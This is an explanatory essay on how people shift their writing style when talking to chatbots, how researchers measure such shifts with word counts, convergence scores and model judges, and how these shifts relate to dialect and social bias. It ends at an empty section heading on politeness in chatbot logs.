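# How people change their language when talking to chatbots, and what this has to do with social bias

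## What a language shift is and where bias can enter

A chatbot is a program that converses with its user. Most chatbots now run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on a great deal of text to produce new text. People do not always write to chatbots the way they write to each other. This difference interests linguists and psychologists because it reflects how people think of machines. It also matters for fairness because adapting one's language takes effort and the wording of a message can affect the answer.

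A customer might write to a human agent, "Hi, I'm looking to plan a trip to Paris next month", and then ask for help with finding good flights and a hotel. To a chatbot, the same customer might write "paris next month. flights hotels?" Both versions come from Zhang and Yu (2025), whose paper *Mind the Gap* compared messages that customers sent to human agents and to chatbots. Zhang and Yu had a language model produce the short version by rewriting the longer one to be blunter, less grammatical and plainer in vocabulary. The example exaggerates the shift, because real customers were only somewhat less polite and less grammatical with chatbots. The short version keeps the destination, the month and the two things to book, but drops the greeting, the full sentences and the phrasing that treats help as a favour.

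### Register shift, convergence and uptake

A register shift is a difference between how a person writes to a chatbot and to a human. It is present from the first message, before the chatbot has written anything. Convergence is when the user's style moves towards the chatbot's during the conversation, or stays closer to it than would be expected by chance. Uptake is when someone uses the chatbot's wording or ideas elsewhere after the conversation has ended.

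A person can do any one of these without the others. A traveller who types the terse Paris message and keeps typing fragments for ten turns, however elaborate the replies, has shifted register but has not converged. Another traveller writes to the chatbot just as she would to a human agent, but after it has used "itinerary" a few times, she starts using that word instead of "plan". She has converged without shifting register. A man asks one question in his usual style, and a week later tells a friend that Paris is "best explored on foot", a phrase from the chatbot's reply. He did not adapt his language during the conversation, but he used the chatbot's wording afterwards.

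Findings that look contradictory often concern different changes. Zhang and Yu found that customers write differently to chatbots, while Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, found that ChatGPT's users converge on it about as much as people converge on each other. Both can be true, because Blevins tested whether users are more likely than usual to use a type of word just after the chatbot has used it. A user who leaves out most articles when writing to a chatbot can still include a few more after a reply that contains some.

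### Why people might write differently to a machine

The communication scholar Howard Giles began to develop communication accommodation theory about fifty years ago to explain when and why people adjust their speech to one another. People tend to converge with a partner's speech, for instance in accent or speed, when they want to reduce the social distance between them, and they keep their own style or diverge when they want to increase it. Giles and Gardikiotis (2025) explain in *Communication Accommodation Theory* that how much people adjust depends on their motive and ability, and on what they expect to be appropriate in the setting. Speakers can overaccommodate, for instance by slowing down and simplifying for a listener who needs neither, or underaccommodate by adjusting less than the listener wants.

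This theory makes no single prediction about how people talk to machines, because the prediction depends on the user's motive. A user who does not care about a chatbot's approval has little reason to converge on its style or be courteous. A user who thinks of it as "my assistant" has more reason, and one who sees humans as one group and machines as another might diverge. Giles and colleagues have asked whether people accommodate to machines out of liking, a sense of shared membership, a wish to look good, or fear. Giles and Gardikiotis answer that it depends on the context, on prior beliefs and on which identities are salient. That is probably right, but it makes the theory hard to refute here. *Mind the Style* (2026), an experiment with a navigation task, found little sign that users adapted to the chatbot's style, but its discussion treats this result as compatible with the theory on the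 grounds that accommodation can be selective.

In *Language style as audience design*, Bell (1984) argued that speakers shape their style mainly for the person they are addressing and, to a lesser degree, for others who may hear. Some of the evidence came from New Zealand radio, where the same newscaster might read the news for two stations from the same studios on the same day, in a consistently different style for each. The leading explanation at the time was that people speak more formally when they pay more attention to their speech, but Bell thought it implausible that a newscaster's attention changed with the station. Bell also reanalysed data on one man's "th" sounds. White noise that kept the man from hearing himself had no consistent effect, but his standard pronunciations fell when he faced away from his interviewer, by 24 percentage points in quiet conditions and by 9 with the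 noise.

How people talk to a machine depends on their partner model, which is researchers' term for a user's beliefs about what the machine can understand and do. According to *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (2025), researchers commonly see audience design as the main driver of this behavior. Audience design predicts that users will leave out what they think is wasted on a chatbot, such as greetings, and simplify or spell out what they think it will struggle with. These habits should weaken as users come to believe that chatbots understand more. Bell's scheme also covers third parties, such as overhearers. It predicts that a user who suspects that an employer reads the transcripts will write a little more carefully.

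People sometimes misjudge what a machine can know, though. Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, showed 327 students recorded exchanges with ChatGPT's voice function. In one, a student asks about the cafeteria's opening hours, is told it is still open, finds the doors locked and replies, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." The chatbot could not have known about the doors, and the remark had a neutral intonation, but participants still expected the chatbot to detect the sarcasm and answer accordingly. Earlier experiments found the same error in people's judgements about human listeners, so it is a limit on audience design in general. The students were also judging somebody else's conversation, which may be easier to get wrong than one's own, or may just be different.

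The third account, known as "computers are social actors", grew out of experiments by the Stanford researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) put it in its strong form, claiming that people's dealings with computers are "fundamentally social and natural, just like interactions in real life". On this view, people respond to social cues automatically, whatever they believe about the machine and however experienced they are, so they should write to chatbots much as they write to people.

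The best-known support is a 1994 experiment on politeness. A computer tutored students, tested them and praised its own performance, and the students then rated it either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, as if students were being polite to the computer that had taught them. That experiment had ten people in each condition. When Heyselaar (2023) repeated it with 132 people, in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, both averages were 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that the effect may hold only while a technology is new, but also points out that people today may assume that two computers share their data, and so be polite to both. The failed replication is therefore weak evidence about chatbots, which have far more social cues than the deliberately plain tutoring program did. Petrasch and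 Jucks expect the theory to apply to chatbots.

An older experiment is stronger evidence against the strong claim, because it looked at the language itself. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) had 130 students discuss by text which items would help them survive in a desert. Every student received replies from the same scripts, but some believed the replies came from a computer program and others believed they came from a student in the next room. Those who thought they were writing to a student wrote 34.9 words per comment, against 27.9 for the rest, and made over four times as many remarks that dealt with the relationship, such as compliments, personal disclosures and the occasional hostile comment. Only the belief differed, so it must have caused the gap. Audience design explains this easily, while the strong social-actors view does not. Even so, the average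 student made nearly three such remarks to the supposed program.

The accounts also differ on what should happen as chatbots improve. In *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2011) ran five experiments in which participants took turns naming pictures with a partner. The researchers described the partner as a person or as a computer, and scripted its responses in both cases. Participants tended to repeat the partner's word for a thing. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, cite earlier research in which people aligned more with computers than with humans, which that research explained by suggesting that speakers accommodate more to a partner whose capacity they believe to be limited. If so, people should repeat a fluent chatbot's words less than a clumsy one's. If people are instead responding to a social partner, repetition could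 stay strong. Blevins suggests that convergence could also be largely unconscious and begin once a model's language is coherent enough, regardless of what the user takes the model to be.

Perhaps no single account has to explain every language shift. People can easily leave out greetings and thanks on purpose, but they mostly don't notice their use of function words, the small grammatical words such as articles and pronouns. A user could drop greetings and thanks because they seem pointless with a machine, and still unknowingly echo the chatbot's function words.

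### Shifts, group differences and bias

Bias enters when shifting burdens some social groups more than others, or when groups are treated differently because of how they write. A shift alone is not a bias. If every customer drops the greeting and still gets the right flights, nobody is worse off.

A difference between groups in how they write to a chatbot does not show that either group has shifted its language. Suppose older customers average 30 words a message with a chatbot and younger customers average 15. If each group's messages to human agents are as long as its messages to the chatbot, neither group has shifted. Now suppose both groups average 15 words with the chatbot, but with human agents older customers average 30 and younger customers average 15. The chatbot's logs would show no difference between the groups, even though older customers halve the length of their messages when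 writing to the chatbot. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to know how each group writes to both chatbots and humans.

Bell made the same distinction for speech, between differences among speakers and differences within one speaker's speech. Some features vary only among speakers. For example, "hock" and "hawk" have the same vowel in some American dialects, but individuals do not change that vowel to suit the occasion.

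### Four points at which bias can enter

Some groups may have to adapt more than others. In the studies of human speech that Bell reviewed, lower-class speakers generally changed their pronunciation a great deal between casual and formal situations, while upper-class speakers changed theirs little. Similarly, a speaker of African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, may rewrite a question in standard English before sending it to a chatbot, while a neighbour who grew up with something close to the standard sends the first draft. The rewriting takes time and may mean hiding part of how the speaker would otherwise choose to come across.

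Users may treat a chatbot according to the social group they infer from its name, voice or picture. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers. Such bias is possible even if the strong social-actors view is wrong, since a user can put less effort into talking to a machine than to a person and still treat a "female" machine worse than a "male" one. An insult does not hurt an AI assistant, as *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (2025) points out, but sexism towards assistants would matter if users carried the habit over to real people or if it contributed to a sexist culture. The evidence on carry-over is unclear.

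A model may give worse answers to some ways of writing. For example, someone who writes in a dialect may get a less accurate or less respectful answer than someone who makes the same request in the standard language. This can happen even if neither person has changed how they write for the chatbot. Researchers test for it with a matched-prompt audit, in which they send a model the same request in two wordings and compare the answers. Polished wording does not always improve the results. When Zhang and Yu restyled customers' messages to resemble those sent to human agents, a model recognised the requests slightly less accurately, possibly because the rewriting had blurred their meaning.

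Finally, stereotypes in the replies may pass to the user. Someone who asks for a job advertisement and gets one that assumes the nurse is a woman may post it unchanged, or come away holding that assumption a little more firmly. If the bias is larger after the exchange than before it, the exchange has amplified it. The user's own wording may play a part, because models accommodate too. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen models continue existing dialogues. The models matched the style of the conversation strongly, often more closely than the original human speakers had. The researchers measured only style, so the result does not show that models echo prejudice, but it does mean that some of what users pick up from a chatbot could be their own language.

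These problems can also hide one another. If a chatbot serves a dialect badly, the people who speak it have good reason to write in standard English instead. If they do, the logs will contain few messages in the dialect and little sign of the problem.

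## How researchers measure the shifts

A study's conclusion about whether people write differently to chatbots depends on where its messages come from and what the researchers calculate from them.

### Where the messages come from

Several of the studies use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their chats. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 1, 2024, and mostly involve GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). The main advantage of such logs is that the users had their own reasons for writing. However, WildChat's "demographic data" consist only of a country, a state and a scrambled version of the user's IP address. They don't include the user's age, gender, ethnicity or first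 language, and the collection has no messages from the same users to other people.

Researchers also have to decide which conversations to include. *Invisible failures* started with 478,498 English transcripts and dropped those the model refused at once and those that WildChat's labels marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. Someone trying to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules may paste in a long prompt that somebody else wrote, so including such prompts changes what the average message looks like.

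A later version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 but is less clean. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period, so it used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of what it judged to be non-conversational activity. *Who Accommodates Whom?* used the same version and accepted conversations with a November 2024 release of GPT-4o, so some of its sample may come from the irregular months. These logs also make it hard to follow one person. After one round of cleaning, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million scrambled addresses, or about 1.4 per address. A household can share an address and one person can have several, so the study treats its results about individual users with caution.

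Other public collections have similar gaps. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) uses WildChat rather than LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations with 25 models, partly because LMSYS-Chat-1M includes less information about its users. Many of its conversations come from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models, and people testing a chatbot may not write as they would if they needed its help.

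Companies have better logs, but outsiders usually cannot check them. The main analysis in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* used conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot that cannot be released, so the study repeated the analysis on WildChat. Zhang and Yu's customer-service logs, unlike WildChat, include messages to human agents. According to *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Zhang and Yu analysed only each customer's first message. This isolates the register shift, but customers who wrote to human agents may still have had different problems from those who wrote to chatbots. If people with complicated complaints end up with human agents, their messages will be longer regardless of who reads them.

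Researchers can also ask survey participants to donate prompts from their own chatbot histories. The survey can record age, gender, ethnicity and language background, so this is probably the easiest way to connect real prompts to social groups. But participants choose which prompts to donate, and they will probably leave out those with bad spelling or subjects that embarrass them.

In a laboratory chat, the researchers set the task and control the chatbot. *Mind the Style* asked 312 people to imagine that they had arrived in a foreign capital without their phone or documents, and gave them eight minutes to find their embassy on a map with a chatbot's help. The study randomly assigned each participant a friendly or a direct version of the chatbot, so a difference between the two groups' messages could be attributed to the chatbot's style. But the participants were paid, and their need for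 an embassy was imaginary. The study recruited only people in the United States whose first language was English and excluded people with dyslexia, so it left out some people who might find adapting hardest. It also had no messages to a human helper for comparison, because the control group followed written directions and sent no messages.

Studies that don't collect conversations between people for comparison often use existing datasets. Blevins used DailyDialog, a set of everyday English dialogues, and conversations from a technical support channel for the Ubuntu operating system. *Who Accommodates Whom?* used Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers on assigned topics. Speech is a poor match for typing. The average Switchboard turn was 18 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), while the average user message in that study's WildChat sample was 324 tokens.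 The Ubuntu chats are a better comparison because people typed them and were asking for the kind of help they now seek from chatbots.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and, in *Mind the Style*, GPT-4.1. These models are several generations behind the chatbots of late 2026. The formulas below work just as well on newer conversations, but the old results may not hold if users now expect chatbots to understand more.

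### Counting function words

Most of the measures start with word counts. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a program that checks each word of a text against category word lists and reports the percentage that falls into each category. *When Small Words Foretell Academic Success*, a study of college admissions essays, used LIWC's lists of about 370 function words and found that articles made up 6.8% of the words in the average essay. The lists include misspellings such as "hes" and "alot", and "I'm" counts as both a pronoun and an auxiliary verb.

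Researchers often study function words because they depend less on the topic than nouns do, and because writers rarely monitor them. But programs such as LIWC, which match words to lists, can misread them. Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, conclude that analysts of large online datasets cannot depend on LIWC without a lot of manual checking. They were concerned with forensic and security work, where a mistake about one author may be serious. Random mistakes matter much less in an average over thousands of chats.

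Errors that always go in the same direction do not average out, though. Python code contains "if", "not", "and" and "for", so when a user pastes in a program, a word counter will count these as English conjunctions, negations and prepositions. In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, 465 of the 1,319 conversations were about coding. Dialect causes a similar problem. A speaker of African American English may write "she nice" where standard English has "she is nice". LIWC would count one fewer auxiliary verb, and a researcher could mistake the speaker's ordinary grammar for a clipped style adopted for the chatbot.

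### The convergence score

Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2025), in *Coordinating Chaos*, reviewed 25 ways to turn counts into a measure of adaptation. They distinguished between people's language being similar overall, becoming more similar, and changing together from one turn to the next. Only three of the measures could detect people becoming more similar. The distinction matters because two people can use very similar language without either responding to the other, and can respond to each other while their language stays very different.

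The score that Blevins used measures moving in step. It comes from Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, who wanted to know whether scriptwriters make film characters echo each other's function words. If A writes a message, B replies, and t is a feature such as negation, then B's convergence towards A is:

P(B's reply has t, given that A's message has t) − P(B's reply has t)

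Suppose a chatbot and a user have 100 exchanges, in each of which the chatbot writes and the user replies. These invented counts show how often each of them uses a negation:

| | Reply has a negation | Reply has none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's message has a negation | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Chatbot's message has none | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The user writes a negation in 18 of the 40 replies to chatbot messages that contain one, a rate of 0.45, and in 30 of all 100 replies, a rate of 0.30. The convergence score is the difference, 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. A score of zero would mean that the chatbot's negations made no difference, and a negative score would mean that the user used negations less often after seeing them.

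Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee designed the formula to treat the two partners differently. If A just writes "What?", there is no article to echo, and they did not want to count an article in B's reply as a failure to adapt. This makes the scores of a chatbot and its user hard to compare. Suppose the user now writes first and the chatbot replies, with the same overlap as before. Negations appear in 30 of the user's messages, in 40 of the chatbot's replies, and in both 18 times. The chatbot's score is 18/30 − 40/100 = 0.20. The association is exactly as strong as before, but the chatbot scores higher than the user did because it uses negations in more of its messages. Chatbots write much longer messages than their users, so they probably use most kinds of function word in a larger share of their messages. Blevins found higher scores for ChatGPT than for its users, and part of that gap could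 be due to this arithmetic.

A shared topic can also produce a positive score. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee checked for this by skipping a turn. In a conversation that runs A1, B2, A3, B4, they compared B4 with A1 instead of A3. B4 is probably still on the same topic as A1 but does not reply to it. The score always fell, sometimes sharply, so topic could not explain all of the echoing.

They also calculated a separate baseline for each pair of characters and discarded pairs with fewer than ten relevant cases. That is difficult with chatbot logs because the conversations are short. Those in Blevins's sample had two to ten exchanges, and Blevins averaged over all the turns in the sample. Pooling the baseline in the same way can make differences between conversations look like convergence. Suppose one user is fixing a printer, and negations appear in 80% of the chatbot's messages and, independently,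 in 80% of the user's replies. Another is planning a holiday, and both rates are 20%. Neither user responds to the chatbot's negations, so each has a score of zero. But if each conversation has 100 exchanges and a researcher pools them, 68 of the 100 replies to messages with negations contain one, compared with 100 of all 200 replies. The pooled score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18, higher than in the example of real echoing above. Applying the same calculation to human conversations, as Blevins did, helps only if their topics vary about as much.

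Message length is another problem, because a long message is more likely to contain any given kind of word. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, found that longer messages tend to get longer replies, and that this explained a significant part of the style matching reported in earlier studies. Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018), in *Not that much power*, re-examined a well-known claim that people adapt more to partners with more power. Once they controlled for features such as message length, the effect vanished or reversed. Litterer and colleagues recommend a regression from the same line of work, which estimates how well one person's use of a word type predicts the other's when length is held constant. Comparisons of how much different social groups echo chatbots need the same adjustment, since the groups may write messages of different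 lengths.

### Language style matching

Language style matching measures overall similarity. For each category of function word, a researcher takes the percentage that each partner uses, p1 and p2, and calculates:

1 − |p1 − p2| / (p1 + p2 + 0.0001)

If prepositions make up 8% of a user's words and 12% of the chatbot's, the score is 1 − 4/20.0001, or about 0.80. Identical percentages give a score of 1. The researcher repeats this for every category and averages the scores. LIWC's *Understanding and Using LSM* explains that the 0.0001 prevents division by zero when neither partner uses any words in a category.

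The score is the same whichever partner comes first, so it cannot show who adapted or whether anyone did. Two people who have never communicated will often get a high score because most English texts contain similar proportions of prepositions and articles.

The matching score is also unreliable for short messages. The median user message in *Who Accommodates Whom?* was 18 tokens long. If an 18-word message contains one preposition, its preposition rate is 5.6%, and it scores 0.63 against a chatbot whose rate is 12%. A second preposition doubles the rate and raises the score to 0.96. A message with no prepositions scores almost zero on prepositions, while two messages that both lack negations match perfectly on negation. Litterer and colleagues cite evidence that length alone can change the score by up to 0.15 when the true level of matching is about the same. By default, LIWC's program combines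 everything a speaker wrote in a conversation, which gives steadier percentages but hides any change from one turn to the next.

Blevins and colleagues applied the same formula to message length, using the lengths of two messages in place of percentages, so a 20-word question and a 200-word answer would score 0.18. They also counted how many of a message's words and proper nouns had appeared in the message before it. This overlap is easy to interpret in a controlled dialogue, but not when users can paste text. If someone pastes the chatbot's draft email back into the chat and adds "make it shorter", almost all the words in that message are the chatbot's.

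### Own partner and random partners

Another approach is to test whether users write more like their own chatbot than like somebody else's. *Who Accommodates Whom?* measured the rates of ten categories of function word in each message. It compared the rates in each user message with those in the chatbot message just before it, and with those in a randomly chosen chatbot message from another conversation. Both comparisons used cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two sets of numbers have the same proportions. The measure of convergence is the difference between the two similarities.

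Suppose that early in their conversations users have a similarity score of 0.60 with their own chatbot and 0.56 with random ones, and that by the tenth turn the scores are 0.64 and 0.56. Users are more similar to their own chatbot from the start, by 0.04, and the gap grows to 0.08. The growth cannot come from a general drift in how everyone writes, because the similarity to random chatbots stays the same. *Who Accommodates Whom?* used a regression that estimates the average gap and its growth separately, so its design is one of the few that can detect people becoming more similar to their chatbot.

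The random partners were not matched by topic, which weakens the test of the average gap. A user debugging a program will sound more like a chatbot discussing that program than one writing a poem, even if neither the user nor the chatbot has adapted. *Who Accommodates Whom?* attributes the large average gaps in coding conversations to topic. Drawing the random messages from other coding conversations would be a fairer test.

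The chatbot can also create a gap on the user's side. If it copies a user who never changes style, that user will still resemble this chatbot more than others. The researchers therefore also compared each chatbot message with the user's previous message. The results depend somewhat on the random draw. Two versions of the user-side analysis with different random partners gave p-values of 0.056 and 0.003 for growth in the gap. The researchers then repeated the analysis with ten sets of random draws, and the growth was statistically significant in all of them.

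Blevins and colleagues could control for topic more closely when studying models, because they could compare a model's reply with the human speaker's real reply at the same point in the dialogue. Researchers cannot do quite the same for users with logs alone, because a log does not show what the user would have written to a person.

### Scores from another language model

Word lists work poorly for qualities such as politeness or clarity. For example, "Could you possibly read the instructions next time?" contains polite words but is not polite. Many researchers therefore have another LLM rate the messages, a method known as LLM-as-judge. The researcher writes a rubric, such as a scale from 1 (rude) to 5 (very polite) with a description of each level, and gives the model one message at a time. The researcher then compares the average rating of messages to chatbots with that of messages to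 people.

The method is cheap and can take context into account, but the scores also reflect the judge's own preferences. In African American English, "He be working late" means that he usually works late. The sentence follows the rules of the dialect, but a judge that equates grammar with standard English would mark it down. If speakers of the dialect avoid such sentences with chatbots, their grammar scores will rise, and a study could report that they write "better" to machines when they have only changed dialect. Politeness scores have similar problems, because a judge trained on one community's standards may rate directness as brusque when another community considers it courteous.

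Model judges may also give longer messages higher scores, or score the same message differently after small changes to the rubric. If a message reveals whether it was sent to a chatbot, the score may reflect assumptions about how people treat chatbots, so researchers should remove names and other clues to the recipient. To test for dialect bias, they can have the judge score the same content in two dialects, using versions that speakers of both consider equally polite. Any consistent difference in politeness scores is then an error in the judge. People, including speakers of those dialects, should also rate a sample of the messages. Agreement with their ratings is better evidence that the judge is accurate than agreement between two models, which may have learned the same prejudices from similar text.

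Percentage changes in rubric scores can also mislead, because they depend on how the scale is numbered. A fall from 4.0 to 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5 is a drop of 15%. If the same five levels are numbered 0 to 4, the scores fall from 3.0 to 2.4, a drop of 20%. A difference in points, together with the spread of the scores, is easier to interpret.

### Style embeddings

An embedding is a long list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. A style embedding model is trained to give similar lists to texts that share a style, whatever their topic. A researcher can then compare the user's messages with the chatbot's by cosine similarity, without first deciding which features matter.

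The disadvantage is that researchers cannot easily tell what the numbers measure. The topic of a message may still affect them, and pasted text will make a user's message look closer in style to the writing of whoever wrote that text. If the training data contained little writing in some dialect, the model may place all of that dialect's speakers close together, which hides the differences among them.

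A null result is just as hard to interpret. When *Mind the Style* compared embeddings, participants' language was no closer to that of the chatbot version they had used than to that of the other version. The researchers could not tell whether participants had failed to converge or had converged in ways the embeddings did not capture. In word counts from the same chats, however, the chatbot's language correlated reliably with the participant's in 15 of 37 LIWC categories. But the chatbot may have been adapting to the participants, since it generated its replies in response to them. The cleaner test is whether people randomly assigned to the friendly chatbot wrote differently from those assigned to the direct one, because participants' writing could not have affected which chatbot they got.

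### What a claim about bias needs

To show that one group adapts more than another, a researcher needs to know who belongs to which group. Style alone is a poor guide to group membership, although it does carry social information. *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, a study of 60,000 university applications, found a link between income and style as measured by LIWC's categories. So the average style in a chatbot log can change because different people have started using the chatbot, even if no individual writes differently.

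Guessing users' groups from their messages misses the people a study of adaptation most needs to find. For example, a program that labels people as speakers of African American English when it finds features of the dialect in their prompts will miss everyone who has switched to standard English for the chatbot.

If the researcher also has each group's messages to humans, the extra adaptation is a difference between two differences:

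(group 1 with humans − group 1 with chatbots) − (group 2 with humans − group 2 with chatbots)

Suppose speakers of one dialect use its features in 20% of their messages to friends and 5% of their messages to a chatbot, while speakers of another dialect use theirs in 12% of messages to friends and 10% to a chatbot. The first group drops 15 percentage points and the second drops 2, so the first group's extra adaptation is 13 points. But people often use less dialect with strangers. If the first group's rate with human customer-service agents is 7% and the second group's is 12%, both groups drop 2 points when they switch to a chatbot, and the extra adaptation disappears. Both comparisons are valid. The comparison with friends includes the general pressure to use standard English outside one's own circle, while the comparison with human agents isolates what the chatbot adds to that pressure.

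To test whether a model gives worse answers to a dialect, researchers need matched prompts more than a human comparison. Suppose they send a model 200 factual questions, each in standard English and in a dialect. It answers 150 questions correctly in both versions, 14 only in standard English, 4 only in the dialect, and 32 in neither. Its accuracy is 82% for standard English and 77% for the dialect, and the gap comes entirely from the 18 questions it answered correctly in only one version. The researchers should also send each version several times, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt.

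The dialect version of a prompt must ask the same thing as the original. A careless translation can change the meaning or produce sentences that nobody would write, so native speakers of the dialect should check it. If the questions have known answers, researchers can score the responses without a judge. If an LLM scores something vaguer, such as how respectful a response is, researchers should hide the user's message from it. Otherwise, a judge that is biased against the dialect may mark down a good response.

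## Messages sent to chatbots compared with messages sent to people

Zhang and Yu of Amazon made the most direct comparison of how people write to LLM chatbots and to other people. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet score customers' messages to human agents and to chatbots on six dimensions, each from 1 to 5. The table shows how the messages to humans scored relative to the messages to chatbots.

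| Dimension | Messages to humans, relative to chatbots | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and formality | +14.5% | below 0.001 |
| Grammar | +5.3% | below 0.001 |
| Lexical diversity (range of vocabulary) | +1.4% | 0.038 |
| Informativeness | −0.5% | 0.535 |
| Clarity | −0.5% | 0.399 |
| Emotional intensity | −0.9% | 0.258 |

Customers were more polite and grammatical with people than with chatbots, but they gave both about the same amount of useful detail and made their requests about equally clear. The vocabulary result is uncertain because Zhang and Yu tested six dimensions, and a standard correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.008.

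Zhang and Yu published only these relative differences, citing data privacy, so the exact gaps in points are unknown, but another result in their paper limits how large they could be. They had Claude rewrite customers' messages to human agents in a fluent, formal style, which raised the average politeness score by 67.5%. The maximum score is 5, so the original messages must have averaged below 3, the middle of the scale, even though they were written to people. If those originals are typical of the messages to humans in the table, the politeness gap was less than 0.4 points, the grammar gap less than 0.2 and the vocabulary gap less than 0.05.

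### How far to trust the comparison

The politeness score combines politeness with formality. The scoring prompt contrasts a polite or formal tone with an "informal/slangy" one, so a friendly message full of slang could lose points without being rude. Some of the 14.5% may therefore be a difference in formality. The prompt sensibly leaves out who received the message, but Zhang and Yu report no human ratings to check Claude's scores against.

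They also describe the messages to chatbots as shorter, but nothing in their results supports this. Length is not one of the six dimensions, and the appendix contains only the prompts for scoring and rewriting messages, where shortness is a goal just once, in the instructions for producing artificially terse messages. The claim may still be true. Zhang and Yu cite a 2024 study by Gnewuch and colleagues of a customer service run by chatbots and humans together, in which customers used more words per message when they knew humans were involved. The students in Shechtman and Horowitz's desert-survival experiment also wrote more when they thought their partner was human.

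A bigger problem is that the study did not randomly assign customers to a human or a chatbot. Messages to human agents were not more emotional or more detailed, as would be expected if people with harder problems had been more likely to reach a human. But people who seek out a human agent might write more formally to everyone, which would produce the same results in the table even if no individual had changed style. The company's data are private, so outsiders cannot check this. *Stylistic Shifts in Human–LLM Conversations*, a paper listed at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, has an almost identical abstract and appears to be the same study, so it does not count as a replication.

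I would still bet on a real shift in politeness, because the gap is too large to be chance and agrees with the experiments.

 The grammar gap is smaller and depends more on what the judge counts as correct.

### What the shift does to software trained on human chats

Companies often build customer-service software from old chats between customers and human agents. If customers write differently to a chatbot, the software will receive messages unlike those it was trained on. Zhang and Yu tested this with an intent classifier, a model that assigns a customer's first message to one of a fixed list of purposes. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on about 13,000 messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 real messages to chatbots.

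The researchers then trained the classifier on the original messages combined with a terse and a formal rewrite of each one, which raised accuracy by 2.9% relative to the original classifier. Training on the terse rewrites alone lowered accuracy by 2.6%, and training on the formal rewrites alone lowered it by 1.8%. They also kept the original classifier and had Claude restyle incoming messages to resemble those sent to humans, which lowered accuracy by 1.9%.

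These changes are small. If the original classifier got 80% of the messages right, a relative gain of 2.9% would raise that to 82.3%, or about 31 more messages out of 1,357. Zhang and Yu mark only this gain as statistically significant, so the three losses could be noise.

If the loss from terse training is real, the most likely reason is that the rewrites were too extreme. In the table above, real customers scored about 5% lower on grammar and about 1% lower on vocabulary with chatbots than with humans. The terse rewrites lowered grammar by 15.8% and vocabulary by 12.8%. In grammar and vocabulary, then, the rewrites used to train the classifier were less like real chatbot messages than the originals were. Shortening a message can also remove the word that distinguishes two similar requests, such as one for a refund and one for a replacement.

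Restyling messages as they arrive can lose details, because the classifier sees only Claude's rewrite. In the combined training set, a bad rewrite does limited harm because the original message is also included. Run-time restyling also picked its target style at random from the messages to humans, regardless of what the customer was asking about. There was little to gain from it, since the two kinds of message were not very different.

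The combined set may have succeeded because its messages were more varied in style, or just because it was three times as large. Zhang and Yu did not test this by adding two rewrites of each message in its original style. They also did not report the classifier's accuracy on messages to humans, so the experiment cannot show that the shift in style made customers harder to understand.

Zhang and Yu report no results by age, dialect or first language, so their study doesn't show whether some groups of customers change their style more than others when they write to a chatbot. This matters for social bias because, if some groups do, software trained on chats between people might misdirect their requests more often.

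### Findings from older chatbots

Even before LLMs, people wrote differently to chatbots than to each other. In *Real conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hill, Ford and Farreras (2015) compared 100 instant-messaging conversations between people with 100 exchanges with Cleverbot, a chatbot that drew its replies from earlier users' messages. People sent Cleverbot more messages than they sent each other, but those messages were shorter, used a narrower vocabulary and contained more swearing.

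Mou and Xu (2017), in *The media inequality*, studied self-presentation, or what people choose to show of themselves to make an impression. They asked 245 participants to read six people's conversations with friends and with Microsoft's chatbot Little Ice. With their friends, the six came across as more open, agreeable, extroverted and conscientious than with the chatbot, and they disclosed more about themselves.

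Researchers have tested only some of this with LLM chatbots. Zhang and Yu found a vocabulary difference in the same direction as Hill's, but it was tiny. Message length depends on what people use the chatbot for. Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, compared long WildChat conversations with Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations between pairs of people about assigned topics. The average message from a ChatGPT user was over eight times as long as the average message in Topical-Chat. But people paste essays and computer code into ChatGPT and not into small talk, so this comparison tests the register shift no better than Hill's did. Hill's study used Cleverbot, which was a toy, and much of the swearing may have come from people seeing how it would respond.

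Self-presentation is harder to study in logs. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, analysed about 825,000 exchanges that 300 people donated from their ChatGPT histories. By mid-2025 most participants had revealed personal data, and the kinds of data had become more varied. This makes it doubtful that people are generally guarded with today's chatbots. But the histories contain no messages to friends, so they cannot show whether the gap that Mou and Xu found has closed.

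### Politeness in real chatbot logs

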